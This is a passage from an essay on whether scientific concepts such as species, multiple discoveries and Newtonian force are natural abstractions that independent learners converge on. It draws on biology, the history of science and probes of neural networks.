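- **Genetic cluster.** A species is a group of organisms whose genomes resemble one another much more than they resemble any outsider's.

Biologists cannot apply the interbreeding definition to fossils or to organisms that reproduce asexually. Even for animals, they have to decide how rare interbreeding must be. Zachos points out that if only complete reproductive isolation counts, horses and donkeys are a single species, because a few of their hybrids have been fertile. At the other extreme, if any diagnostic trait is enough, almost every isolated population is a species.

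The bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Shigella* show how much the definitions can differ. Most *E. coli* live harmlessly in the gut, while *Shigella* invades the cells lining the gut and causes dysentery. Microbiologists divide *Shigella* into four species.

| Definition | Verdict on *E. coli* and *Shigella* |
|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Unclear, because both reproduce by dividing, although they can exchange DNA |
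| Descent | *Shigella* is not a natural group, because several branches of *E. coli* became *Shigella* independently |
| Ecological role | At least two species, one harmless and one that invades cells |
| Genetic cluster | One species |

Microbiologists have known about the mismatch for decades but have kept both names, largely because doctors need to tell dysentery from a harmless infection.

The choice of definition can also change the number of species. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under both a phylogenetic and a non-phylogenetic definition. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species. If the same animals are divided among 148 species instead of 100, the average species has about a third fewer members, so more species will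 look endangered. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* discusses this "taxonomic inflation" and whether the wish to protect animals has influenced how biologists classify them. The 48% is probably not typical of all organisms, since biologists are more likely to reclassify a group when they expect the result to change.

### One category, several or none

Philip Kitcher, who also allowed "phlogiston" and "gene" to have more than one use, defended pluralism about species in 1984. He argued that no single classification serves both biologists who want to explain organisms by their structure and those who want to explain them by their history. John Dupré went further, holding that divisions made for purposes outside science, such as cooking, can be as real as scientific ones. Marc Ereshefsky argued in 1992 that interbreeding, natural selection and common descent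 produce different kinds of lineage, which often overlap only partly. He proposed that biologists drop the word "species" and use a separate term for each kind.

Richard Boyd tried to explain how a group can be natural without a strict definition. In his account, the members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties, none of them essential, that some causal process keeps together. Robins tend to have red breasts, a certain song and eggs of a certain size. An albino robin lacks the red breast but is still a robin. The cluster persists because robins inherit their traits from common ancestors, mate with other robins and face similar pressures from their surroundings.

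Boyd's account fits well with Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. In an English garden, either a bird's plumage or its song is usually enough to identify its species, which is the redundancy condition. Once we know the species, the plumage gives little further information about the song, which is mediation. The fit is imperfect because plumage and song also depend on the bird's sex and age. A larger difficulty for Boyd is that the processes he mentions don't always occur together. Mating links the members of a robin population, but only ancestry and shared pressures keep bacteria that reproduce by dividing similar. A biologist who has to decide which process matters most faces the pluralist's question again.

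Zachos accepts that lions and dandelions each exist as a group with a real history, but raises the more radical question of whether the two groups are the same sort of thing. Biologists already treat the higher ranks, such as family and order, largely as conventions, and the rank of species may be one as well. If so, a count of species adds up unlike things. Zachos quotes the geneticist Jody Hey's complaint about such counts that "we do not know just what they are counts of".

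The philosopher Henry Taylor has argued that biologists should do without any concept of species. Why Evolution Is True's *A misguided philosopher claims that species don't exist* (2019) replies that he ignores how nature is divided, and defends Mayr's definition. Butlin and Stankowski (2020), in *Is it time to abandon the biological species concept?*, also defend it, arguing that sexual organisms form more or less distinct clusters and that the contrast between breeding within groups and isolation between them helps explain why. This is a good argument that some groups are real, but it does not show that the groups biologists call species in bacteria, mosses and mammals have anything important in common.

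### Whether the definitions describe stages of one process

The zoologist Kevin de Queiroz offers a way to reconcile the definitions. In *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (2005), he argues that they all share the idea of a separately evolving lineage, meaning a population, or a set of connected populations, that continues through time and has its own evolutionary fate. He proposes to make this the only requirement for being a species. The inability to interbreed, diagnostic traits and the other criteria would then count as evidence that two lineages have separated. *Species Concepts and Species Delimitation* (2007) adds that lineages acquire these properties at different times as they diverge.

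Suppose a river divides a population of beetles. After some thousands of generations, every beetle on the north bank has a red spot. Later the northern beetles switch to a different plant, and much later they can no longer breed with the southern ones. A biologist who relies on diagnostic traits counts two species as soon as all the northern beetles have the spot. One who relies on ecological role counts two after the change of plant, and a follower of Mayr does so only when the two groups can no longer interbreed. The three biologists can agree about what happened to the beetles, and in the end they will also agree on the number of species.

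If de Queiroz is right, the long list of definitions is poor evidence for pluralism, because most of them are tests for the same thing. *On the failure of modern species concepts* makes a similar argument and traces the confusion to Mayr, who in 1942 gave several procedures for identifying species the status of concepts.

Conix (2022), in *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, checked whether biologists have accepted this solution. Relative to the growth of the literature, citations of three leading papers on the lineage view rose steadily between 1998 and 2019, while citations of papers on the other definitions fell. Since about 2005, more papers have had "species delimitation" in their titles than "species concept", so biologists seem to have turned from defining species to finding them. But none of the general biology textbooks Conix examined reports a consensus. Among evolutionary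 biology textbooks, Scott Freeman's reports one, while Douglas Futuyma's did so in 2013 but dropped the claim from the next edition. Citations are also uncertain evidence of acceptance, since biologists may cite de Queiroz to move on to other matters.

Conix also reports James Mallet and Ereshefsky's objection that the lineage definition is too abstract to settle anything and moves the problem to the choice of test. Zachos explains that this is because independence comes in degrees and the tree of life consists of lineages within lineages. Human families are lineages, and so are the populations of two neighbouring valleys. Statistical methods that detect separate lineages in DNA will find many that nobody would call species. In the beetle example, the lineages had begun to separate before the red spot spread, and de Queiroz's definition does not specify how separate they must be.

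An experiment with taxonomists, the biologists who name and classify organisms, gives some idea of how much disagreement this causes. In *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in grey-area taxa*, Conix, Cuypers and colleagues gave 447 taxonomists short descriptions of a fictional plant, frog and flatworm. Each description proposed a new species on debatable evidence. The researchers varied the details and asked whether the taxonomists agreed with the proposal. Over ten versions, an average of 28% took the minority view, with a range of about 18% to 46%.

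A taxonomist's preferred definition made almost no difference to whether they accepted a proposed species. The flatworm descriptions tested this best, because some reported that the proposed species exchanged genes with a related group. Followers of Mayr should reject such a species, but Conix and colleagues estimated that about 63% of them would accept it. The kind of evidence mattered much more. Taxonomists were considerably more willing to accept the frog as a species when the description reported a difference in its DNA than when it reported only further differences in shape.

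These results should make us cautious about the 48% difference that Agapow and colleagues found. Biologists who prefer phylogenetic definitions also tend to look at DNA, which reveals differences that are invisible on a museum specimen, so the extra species may result more from the data than from the definition. The experiment has limits, since taxonomists rarely decide from a 150-word summary or judge organisms outside their speciality, and the respondents were volunteers.

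De Queiroz therefore seems right that much of the dispute is about evidence and timing, but two disagreements remain. First, biologists still have to decide how independent a population must be to count as a separate species, and they can't settle that by collecting more data about a partly separated population. Second, some groups that biologists find useful are not lineages at any stage. *Shigella*, for example, arose several times, and its branches will not become one lineage with time. De Queiroz can say that *Shigella* is a way of life rather than a species, but doctors would still need a name for it.

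### How people without Western biology name birds and plants

In 1928 Mayr collected birds in the mountains of western New Guinea with the help of local hunters. He distinguished 137 species. The hunters had 136 names for them, using the same name for two species of inconspicuous warbler. People who had never studied biology would be unlikely to divide the birds so similarly if species were only a convention of biologists.

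Jared Diamond found a similar match in the 1960s among the Fore, who live in the highlands of eastern New Guinea. To test whether their classification extended to new cases, he took some Fore men to a region with many birds they had never seen and asked which familiar bird each new bird most resembled. For 91 of 103 species, they chose the group closest in the scientific classification. This is better evidence than a match between two lists of names, because the men could not have learned the answers from experience with those birds.

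Plant names match scientific species less well. Brent Berlin and his colleagues studied the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, who had 471 basic names for plants. About six in ten of these names corresponded to exactly one botanical species. Most of the others covered several species, and only 17 divided a species that botanists treat as one. The best example of a divided species is the bottle gourd, which the Tzeltal grow in several shapes to make different containers. A few years earlier, the same researchers had concluded from a smaller sample that most of the names did not match.

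The mismatches tend to follow people's interests. The Fore had a single word for all butterflies, although butterfly species are about as easy to tell apart as bird species. Agreement also weakens above the level of species. The Kalam, another people of highland New Guinea, do not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird at all. Purpose does affect which distinctions people make, as the pluralist says. But people who pay attention to birds rarely draw the lines between them in very different places, which is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

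The anthropologist Scott Atran suggests that the human mind also contributes. He and his colleagues compared Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala with students in Michigan. They told people that some members of a group had a certain property, such as susceptibility to a disease, and asked whether other members would have it too. Villagers and students alike were most confident when the group was at roughly the level of "oak" or "trout". They were much less confident about "tree" or "fish", and narrowing the group further than "oak" added little confidence. The students showed this pattern even though many could hardly tell one tree from another. Atran concludes that people everywhere expect living things to come in kinds with a hidden nature, whatever they have learned about particular kinds.

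If Atran is right, the agreement between Mayr and the hunters is weaker evidence about non-human learners than it appears, because they all had human vision and the same expectations. But an innate expectation that birds come in kinds does not explain why people choose the same 136 boundaries. Most of that information must come from the birds themselves.

The studies also have a geographical limit. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* notes that most organisms in any one place interbreed only with their own kind, which is why species look obvious there. Many disputes among taxonomists concern populations that live far apart, and a hunter in one valley never has to decide whether a slightly different bird on an island 500 kilometres away belongs to the same species.

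### The gap between bacterial genomes

Bacteria allow a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis that doesn't depend on human vision. The test is also harder for the hypothesis to pass, because bacteria can reproduce without mating and take up genes from distant relatives, so they might form a continuum with no species.

Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. For each pair, their program matched up the stretches of DNA the two genomes share and estimated the percentage of identical letters in them. Of the eight billion comparisons, about 680 million gave a similarity between 76% and 100%. Only 17 million of these, or 2.5%, fell between 83% and 95%, whereas an even spread would have put half of them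 there.

The gap also matched the existing names. Genomes with the same species name were at least 95% similar in 98.5% of comparisons. Genomes that were at least 95% similar had the same name in 93.1% of comparisons, and most of the exceptions were between *E. coli* and *Shigella*.

Murray, Gao and Wu (2021) objected in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* that biased sampling could produce the same pattern.

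1. Few pairs will fall in the middle range even if there is no gap. Two people chosen at random from the whole world are almost never second cousins, simply because nearly everyone is more distantly related than that. Murray and colleagues simulated 3,000 genomes that diverged at a constant rate, with no species boundaries, and only 0.11% of the pairs were between 83% and 95% similar. In the real data it was 0.21%.
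2. The peak above 95% could come from sequencing near-copies. Laboratories have sequenced thousands of *E. coli* genomes, many of them because the strains cause disease. When Murray and colleagues added two very close relatives to each of just 30 of the simulated genomes, a second peak appeared.

They then returned to the real data and took the two least similar genomes from each of 397 named species. The peak near 100% flattened out. The match with existing names also weakened when they compared each of 3,000 genomes, chosen to represent the diversity of bacteria, with its closest match in a larger set. Only 73.4% of the pairs with the same name were at least 95% similar, and 83.3% of the pairs above 95% had the same name.

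In a published reply, Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) pointed out that picking the least similar members of each species removes information about which genomes are common and gives great weight to a few misnamed genomes. Their better argument uses DNA taken directly from seawater, soil or the gut, without growing any bacteria in the laboratory. When researchers match fragments of this DNA to a reference genome, they usually find many fragments more than 95% identical to it and few between 85% and 95%, which indicates that bacteria of intermediate similarity exist but are rare.

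Rodriguez-R and colleagues also concede that 95% is not a fixed boundary. For some ocean microbes the gap lies around 90–92%, while strains of the anthrax bacterium are all more than 99% alike. The figure does not carry over to animals either. Humans and chimpanzees are about 98.5% identical by this kind of measure, so a 95% rule would put them in one species.

Later work supports the existence of clusters more strongly than a universal threshold. *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage* (2025) describes 105 genomes from single cells of SAR11, a very common group of ocean bacteria. The researchers found a gap, but between about 86% and 91% similarity. They took the cells straight from the sea, so the gap could not have come from the choice of which strains to grow. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population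 dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* (2024) reports discrete species of lake bacteria even when the samples came from different continents. By contrast, *Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage* (2025) reports no single boundary in *Nostoc*, a group of photosynthetic bacteria. Some branches had gaps, at various levels of similarity, and others formed a continuum.

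Different definitions sometimes pick out the same bacterial groups. *Reassessing taxonomy and virulence in the Fusobacterium nucleatum group* (2025) divided a group of mouth bacteria by looking for signs of recent gene exchange, the nearest bacterial equivalent of interbreeding. The 12 resulting units matched the clusters based on overall similarity very closely. This is good evidence for convergence within that group, because recent gene exchange and overall similarity can divide bacteria differently.

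There can also be more than one gap. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* (2023) examined 18,123 complete genomes from 330 species and found a second gap, between 99.2% and 99.8% similarity. About 236,000 pairs of genomes fell in that range, compared with the 642,000 expected if pairs above 96% were spread evenly. The sampling objection may apply here too, since many of the most similar genomes probably come from the same outbreaks. But if both gaps are real, bacteria form two sets of clusters, one inside the other, and biologists have to choose which set to call species.

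### What working biologists do with the definitions

*What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?* (Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević, 2017) reports a survey of 193 biologists in Europe and the United States, not all of whom answered every question. About 32% said they most often used Mayr's definition in their research and 17% a phylogenetic one, while 12% used none. Four in five thought that no single definition suits all of biology, and only a third thought having one would be desirable. About 40% said species are real, 41% called them concepts that adequately represent groups of organisms, and 16% called them convenient labels.

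Biologists can be both pluralists and realists about species. In a survey by Pušić and colleagues, 39% of those who rejected a single definition still thought species were real. More surprisingly, about half of the respondents said that every member of a species must share certain traits, a view that most philosophers of biology think Darwin made untenable. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited people by asking heads of department to pass the survey on.

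Stankowski and Ravinet (2021) surveyed biologists for *Quantifying the use of species concepts* and found that two randomly chosen respondents would most likely disagree about what a species is. The respondents used 16 different approaches, according to The New York Times (2024). Researchers with similar training who studied the same organisms were less likely to disagree. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts this, because such researchers have similar data and aims, but they may also agree because they had the same teachers.

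Conservationists work with even less agreement on theory. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* (2026) reports a survey of the expert groups that help compile the main international list of threatened species. Only a few of the mammal groups and the bird authority said they based their decisions on a particular definition. The plant and invertebrate groups mentioned no disputes about classification.

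A biologist can identify a polar bear from its colour, skull, diet or DNA, and nearly every definition of species gives the same answer because its lineage separated from the grizzly's long enough ago for most of these differences to build up. Polar bears and grizzlies occasionally produce fertile cubs, but too rarely to blur the distinction between them. The choice of definition matters when the clues conflict, as they do for young lineages and many microbes. So biologists can share the concept of a polar bear, and have good evidence for it, without sharing a concept of species. The same could be true of other learners. A second science that studied life on Earth would probably recognise polar bears, but we have much less reason to expect it to put polar bears, dandelions and *E. coli* at the same rank.

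Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the particular groups are therefore much stronger candidates for natural abstractions than the species category itself. The hypothesis could still allow for several natural categories, such as interbreeding groups and genetic clusters, that biologists all call "species". Pluralists would accept that too, provided that the choice of category depends on what the biologist wants to know.

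### The four questions for species

Biologists used the word "species" long before Darwin and still use it, despite proposals by Ereshefsky and others to drop it. They kept the word when they stopped seeing species as fixed and created by God and began seeing them as populations that evolve and split.

Names for particular species usually refer to something, though not always to a single lineage, as *Shigella* shows. The general term "species" may refer to several kinds of group, or to a stage in a process that has no sharp beginning.

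Many of the regularities that early naturalists relied on still hold. Members of a species usually resemble one another and produce offspring like themselves, and in any one place they seldom breed with other species. But biologists have abandoned the belief that the boundaries between species never change.

A modern biologist with enough DNA from the birds of one New Guinea valley could work out almost exactly which groups of birds Mayr's hunters would have named. She would need the same groups to study the birds' diets or diseases. But even with every genome on Earth, she could not calculate the number of species until she had decided how separate two lineages must be to be different species.

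## Separating independent discoveries from inherited ideas

A concept may survive a change of theory because it reflects something in the world, or because students keep what their teachers taught them. Most of the agreement described so far was between people who had learned from one another. Lavoisier learned to group burning with rusting from chemists who believed in phlogiston, and Lorentz knew Fresnel's formulas before he derived them again. Mayr and the New Guinea hunters are an exception, because neither had taught the other to name birds.

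Students inherit more than a field's vocabulary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists in a settled field share concepts, a sense of which problems are worth solving, and a stock of solved problems that they imitate. Students also inherit instruments that earlier scientists built to measure the quantities they cared about. A scientific revolution usually replaces only some of this.

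### Counting related cases

Suppose a historian finds ten concepts that all survived a change of theory. If the cases have causes in common, they carry less weight than ten separate ones. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of cases, ρ is the correlation between any two of them, and n_eff is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate of the survival rate.

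Suppose one shared cause, such as a textbook everyone learned from, has a 60% chance of determining each concept's fate, and otherwise each fate is determined separately. The chance that the textbook determines both of two fates is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which in this model is also their correlation, ρ. Ten cases then count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.36), or about 2.4, independent cases.

| Chance that the shared cause decides a case | Correlation | Ten cases count as | Upper limit, however many cases |
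|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | None |
| 30% | 0.09 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last column matters most. If the shared cause is strong, a historian who collects a hundred more cases from the same tradition learns almost nothing new about the survival rate.

Anthropologists have known this difficulty since the 1880s as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out that societies with the same custom may have copied it from one another. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes a method he published in 1975 for calculating how many non-redundant societies a sample contains. Nobody has made a similar calculation for scientific concepts, so the 60% is only an illustration. Inheritance also raises the survival rate itself, and correcting the sample size doesn't remove that effect.

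### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Better evidence would come from people who reached the same idea without learning it from each other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently, including calculus, sunspots, natural selection and the telephone. They collected the cases from histories of science and technology, and generally followed the historians on who deserved credit. They admitted that the contributions were sometimes unequal. For example, Laplace described the formation of the solar system in more detail than Kant had. They left out the circulation of the blood because its two claimants' contributions differed too much.

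Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says multiple discoveries suggest that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder hypothesis of 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. But he also warned that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed.

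Merton's explanation of these cases weakens them as evidence for convergence. He thought scientists who work far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. If so, they can make the same mistakes, and Merton noted that they sometimes do. Ogburn and Thomas's list credits both Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken with a theory biologists have since abandoned, that the skull consists of modified vertebrae.

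The discovery of oxygen shows how to separate independent discoveries from inherited ideas. Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden and Joseph Priestley in England each isolated the gas in the 1770s. They found the same gas because it exists in nature, but they both explained it by phlogiston because they had inherited that theory.

### What chance predicts

The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that many multiple discoveries are coincidences. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. Several men reach for some apples, and none reach for others. The chance that exactly k men reach for a given apple is about 1/(e × k!), where e is 2.718. This is a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, unconnected events. The table compares this distribution with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton studied.

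| People who made the same discovery | Expected by chance | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

Simonton concluded in 1978 that chance predicts almost all of the variation in both Merton's and Ogburn and Thomas's collections of multiple discoveries. In his chance model, more than a third of the available discoveries are never made, so multiples don't prove that any particular discovery was inevitable. In 1979 Simonton compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the intellectual climate of the time and then individual genius.

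The model fits badly in the bottom row. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found more large groups of co-discoverers than the model predicts in Merton's collection, in Simonton's 1,434 cases, in 880 cases from a database of protein structures and in 624 cases of their own. They take this as support for inevitability. They identified the 624 cases using the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index is too vague to identify breakthroughs, but that criticism does not apply to the other three collections. A simpler explanation of the large groups is that many scientists work on the same problems because those problems look important.

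Simonton's argument is strong against the claim that discoveries happen on schedule, but much weaker against convergence. Price's model treats discoveries as separate apples, so it assumes that two people who reach for the same apple make the same discovery. Chance can explain how often that happens, but not why discoveries come in separate units. The divisions between them may come from the world or from the scientists' shared education.

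### How often somebody else would have got there

Lists of multiples also don't show what share of all discoveries were made independently more than once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out the same structure in 2.9% of cases.

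If a given result has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy thinks plausible for obviously important work, that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that the main discoveries of science don't depend on particular researchers, but that smaller ones do.

Wars have separated scientists, providing a partial test of whether they develop the same ideas independently. After the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had hardly studied. One American struggled with a problem for 20 years before asking a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had worked extensively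 on such problems.

Concepts diverge when two communities study the same topic and divide it up differently. Soviet and American mathematicians instead worked on different topics, so one group could lack a concept simply because it hadn't studied the relevant topic. The Americans could use Soviet results once they saw them, which suggests that the underlying concepts matched. But both groups had learned the same mathematics before they separated, so they may have inherited those concepts rather than discovered them independently.

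### The rediscovery of Mendel

In *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, Moore gives reasons to doubt the usual story that three botanists independently worked out Mendel's laws in 1900 and then found his 1866 paper. NHGRI's *1900*, a page from the US government's genome institute, repeats this story. If the story were right, it would be a rare case of three people independently repeating a lost discovery.

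Hugo de Vries, in Amsterdam, presented his results on 26 March 1900. He had always called traits "active" or "latent", but now used Mendel's words "dominant" and "recessive" without mentioning Mendel. He also changed the ratio he reported for an earlier experiment. In the 1890s he had crossed hairy and hairless campions and got 99 hairy plants and 54 hairless ones in the second generation. He first described this as two thirds to one third, and in 1900 as three quarters to one quarter. The first ratio fits the counts much better. If the true ratio were 3:1, a sample of 153 plants would be this far off only about three times in a thousand.

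Carl Correns, in Tübingen, received de Vries's paper on 21 April and mailed his own the next day. He had already mentioned Mendel's research in print in December 1899. Erich von Tschermak, a young botanist in Austria, reported a ratio of about 3:1 but never explained why it occurred. Innovations Report's *Early History of Genetics Revised* describes research by Uwe Hoßfeld and others that adds Tschermak's brother Armin as a fourth rediscoverer, but including him doesn't make the rediscoveries more independent.

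Not everyone accepts the sceptical account. *The Rediscovery of Mendel's Laws of Heredity* says that de Vries had seen 3:1 ratios in his own hybrids during the 1890s. *Recognizing Mendel* (Zevenhuizen 2021) notes that decades of research on the claims of independence have had "various outcomes". Still, the campion figures and the change of vocabulary make it likely that de Vries's final interpretation owed much to Mendel.

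Correns, de Vries and Tschermak also did not share one concept. Correns understood that hereditary factors come in pairs that separate, and he placed the process in the cell nucleus. De Vries had his own theory of hereditary particles, and before 1900 he held that they could readily switch between active and latent. Tschermak contradicted himself about dominance within a single paragraph. Mendel had been looking for a law of how hybrids form and develop, and Moore thinks he had no idea of paired particles. The historian Onno Meijer suggests that Correns knew of some differences between his view and Mendel's but stressed the similarities to undermine de Vries's claim to priority. If he is right, the apparent agreement came partly from this dispute over priority.

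Anyone can check Mendel's 3:1 ratio by growing peas and counting, so it doesn't matter whether the botanists who reported it in 1900 found it independently. Independence does matter for treating the idea of paired factors as evidence of convergence, and at most one of those botanists reached that idea without Mendel's help.

### Whether a successful science could have had different contents

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked in 2000 whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply the same correct results. Inevitabilists think it would. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, for example, has said that intelligent aliens anywhere would reach our account of protons and supernovae. Contingentists disagree, and the sociologist Andrew Pickering argued that physics could have been just as successful without quarks. Hacking rated himself a two on a scale from one to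 five, where five is the most contingentist.

Inevitabilists often challenge their opponents to produce an alternative science. Léna Soler, a French philosopher of science, thinks this demand is unfair, because a real rival would need the decades of work and money that went into the science we have. She also points out that an inevitabilist can dismiss almost any candidate as less successful, as equivalent to existing science, or as something scientists will eventually combine with it. Her complaint is fair, but it also means contingentists have few finished examples to offer.

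Quantum mechanics is perhaps the best case for each side. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg built a theory from tables of numbers linked to an atom's jumps between energy levels, without picturing what the electron was doing. A few months later Erwin Schrödinger built one from waves. He disliked Heisenberg's approach, yet in 1926 he showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent in essentials. The inevitabilist can say that the world forced both men to equivalent theories, although they had similar training and were trying to explain the same spectra.

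The contingentist's example is the theory that Louis de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm completed in 1952, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. It makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for the experiments that both theories cover. The historian James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists could well have adopted it in the 1920s, and that textbooks would then treat the standard version as an oddity. This is a strong case because physicists actually developed the rival theory. But both theories contain the wave, the electron's charge and the energy levels of the atom. They disagree about what exists underneath, which is also where theories have changed most in the historical record.

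The English zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas range from green to yellow instead of falling into Mendel's two classes, but he died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished. The historian Gregory Radick thinks that if Weldon had lived, biologists might have treated Mendel's ratios as special cases and put more emphasis on how a gene's effect varies with its surroundings. They would still have needed the concept of inherited differences, but they might have had little use for the idea of "the gene for" a trait.

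### Discoveries that came early

Some discoveries were made when no one else was close to making them independently. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, about a century before anyone built one. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, and by 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann were describing gravity as curved spacetime. David Hilbert nearly beat him to the final equations in 1915, but Hilbert had started from Einstein's ideas. Without Einstein, physicists might have waited decades for the theory.

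A long delay before a later discovery is compatible with convergence, as long as the later discoverer finds the same thing. In 1970 Stanley Deser derived Einstein's equations without starting from curved spacetime. He treated gravity as an ordinary field, like the electromagnetic field, and required it to act on its own energy. Deser knew which equations he was aiming for, so he was not an independent discoverer. But his derivation shows that there was a second route to the equations, and that someone who took it might have thought of curvature as a consequence of the theory instead of its foundation.

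Lost work gives cleaner evidence of independent discovery because nobody can copy it. Henry Cavendish left much of his research unpublished, and Merton observed that other people later made many of the same discoveries (cited by University of Turku). In 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the electrical force driving it. Georg Ohm published this law in 1827, before Cavendish's notes were printed in 1879. Ohm measured current with a magnetic needle, while Cavendish judged it by the strength of the shocks he gave himself.

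### Crediting the world with what is left

These cases suggest a procedure for weighing any agreement between two learners.

1. Divide the agreement into parts. Scheele and Priestley agreed about a gas and about phlogiston, and the two agreements had different causes.
2. List what the learners shared under four headings: data, senses and instruments, language and teachers, and aims.
3. For each part, ask whether something on the list would have produced the agreement even if the world had been different. A shared textbook can explain a shared explanation, but it can't make a candle burn brighter in a jar.
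4. Credit the world only with the agreement that the list leaves unexplained.

| Learners | What they shared | Agreement left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fresnel and Lorentz | Measurements, mathematics and aims; Lorentz knew the formulas | Some, since the amplitude kept its role in a theory with different foundations |
| Scheele and Priestley | Phlogiston theory and similar equipment | The gas, but not the explanation |
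| De Vries and Correns | Mendel's paper, cell biology and the study of hybrids | The ratio in suitable plants, but little of the concept |
| Cavendish and Ohm | European physics and its aims, but not instruments | The proportion between current and electrical force |
| Maya and Babylonian astronomers | The sky, human eyes and a wish to predict | Venus as a single body with a cycle of about 584 days |

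The last pair is the most independent, because the two groups' ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. It also concerns one of the easiest things to notice in the sky. The same procedure applies to machines, since two language models trained on the same web pages may have inherited the same ideas from them.

If the remaining agreement depends on shared senses or aims, it supports the convergent abstraction hypothesis but not the natural abstraction hypothesis. We can't use history to compare the two much further, because every learner in the table had a human brain.

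## Testing models that were not taught the human concept

Neural networks do not have human brains, and researchers can control their training data, so researchers can run an experiment that historians cannot. They train a network on data about some part of the world, leave out the concept that scientists use to describe it, and check whether the network has come to use that concept anyway.

The data or the network's design can spoil the experiment by introducing the human concept, which the network then inherits instead of learning it independently. Researchers can also spoil it by looking only for human concepts, since they may overlook whatever else the network has learned.

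### Predicting planets without Newton's laws

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. Later in the century Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The same force explained the tides and falling bodies, which Kepler's ellipses could not explain.

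In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions well also learns Newton's concept of force. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit to the true values.

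To find out what the predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities. A learner that relies on the state should therefore treat two planets in the same state alike, even when learning something new about them. The probe has four steps.

1. Make up a quantity that can be calculated from the state.
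2. Train the network a little further on a few examples of that quantity.
3. Record what it predicts for other planets.
4. Repeat with many made-up quantities, and check whether planets in similar states consistently get similar predictions while planets in different states do not.

A few examples fit many rules, so no single prediction counts as wrong. The probe measures only whether the network's default rules depend on the state. With 100 made-up quantities, the transformer gave similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in very similar states.

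Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force itself, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. A simpler learner given the true state recovered Newton's law for every sample, so the force could be learned from the right starting point. The program always returns some formula, and it returns nonsense when the predictions follow no simple law, so the strange formulas should not be taken literally.

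An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, without showing them a board. The networks' top choices were legal at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. That is an abstraction suited to a narrow task, as the pluralist would expect.

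These results seem to count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since force is among the most successful summaries physics has produced. But the transformer had trouble with something more basic than force.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on memory
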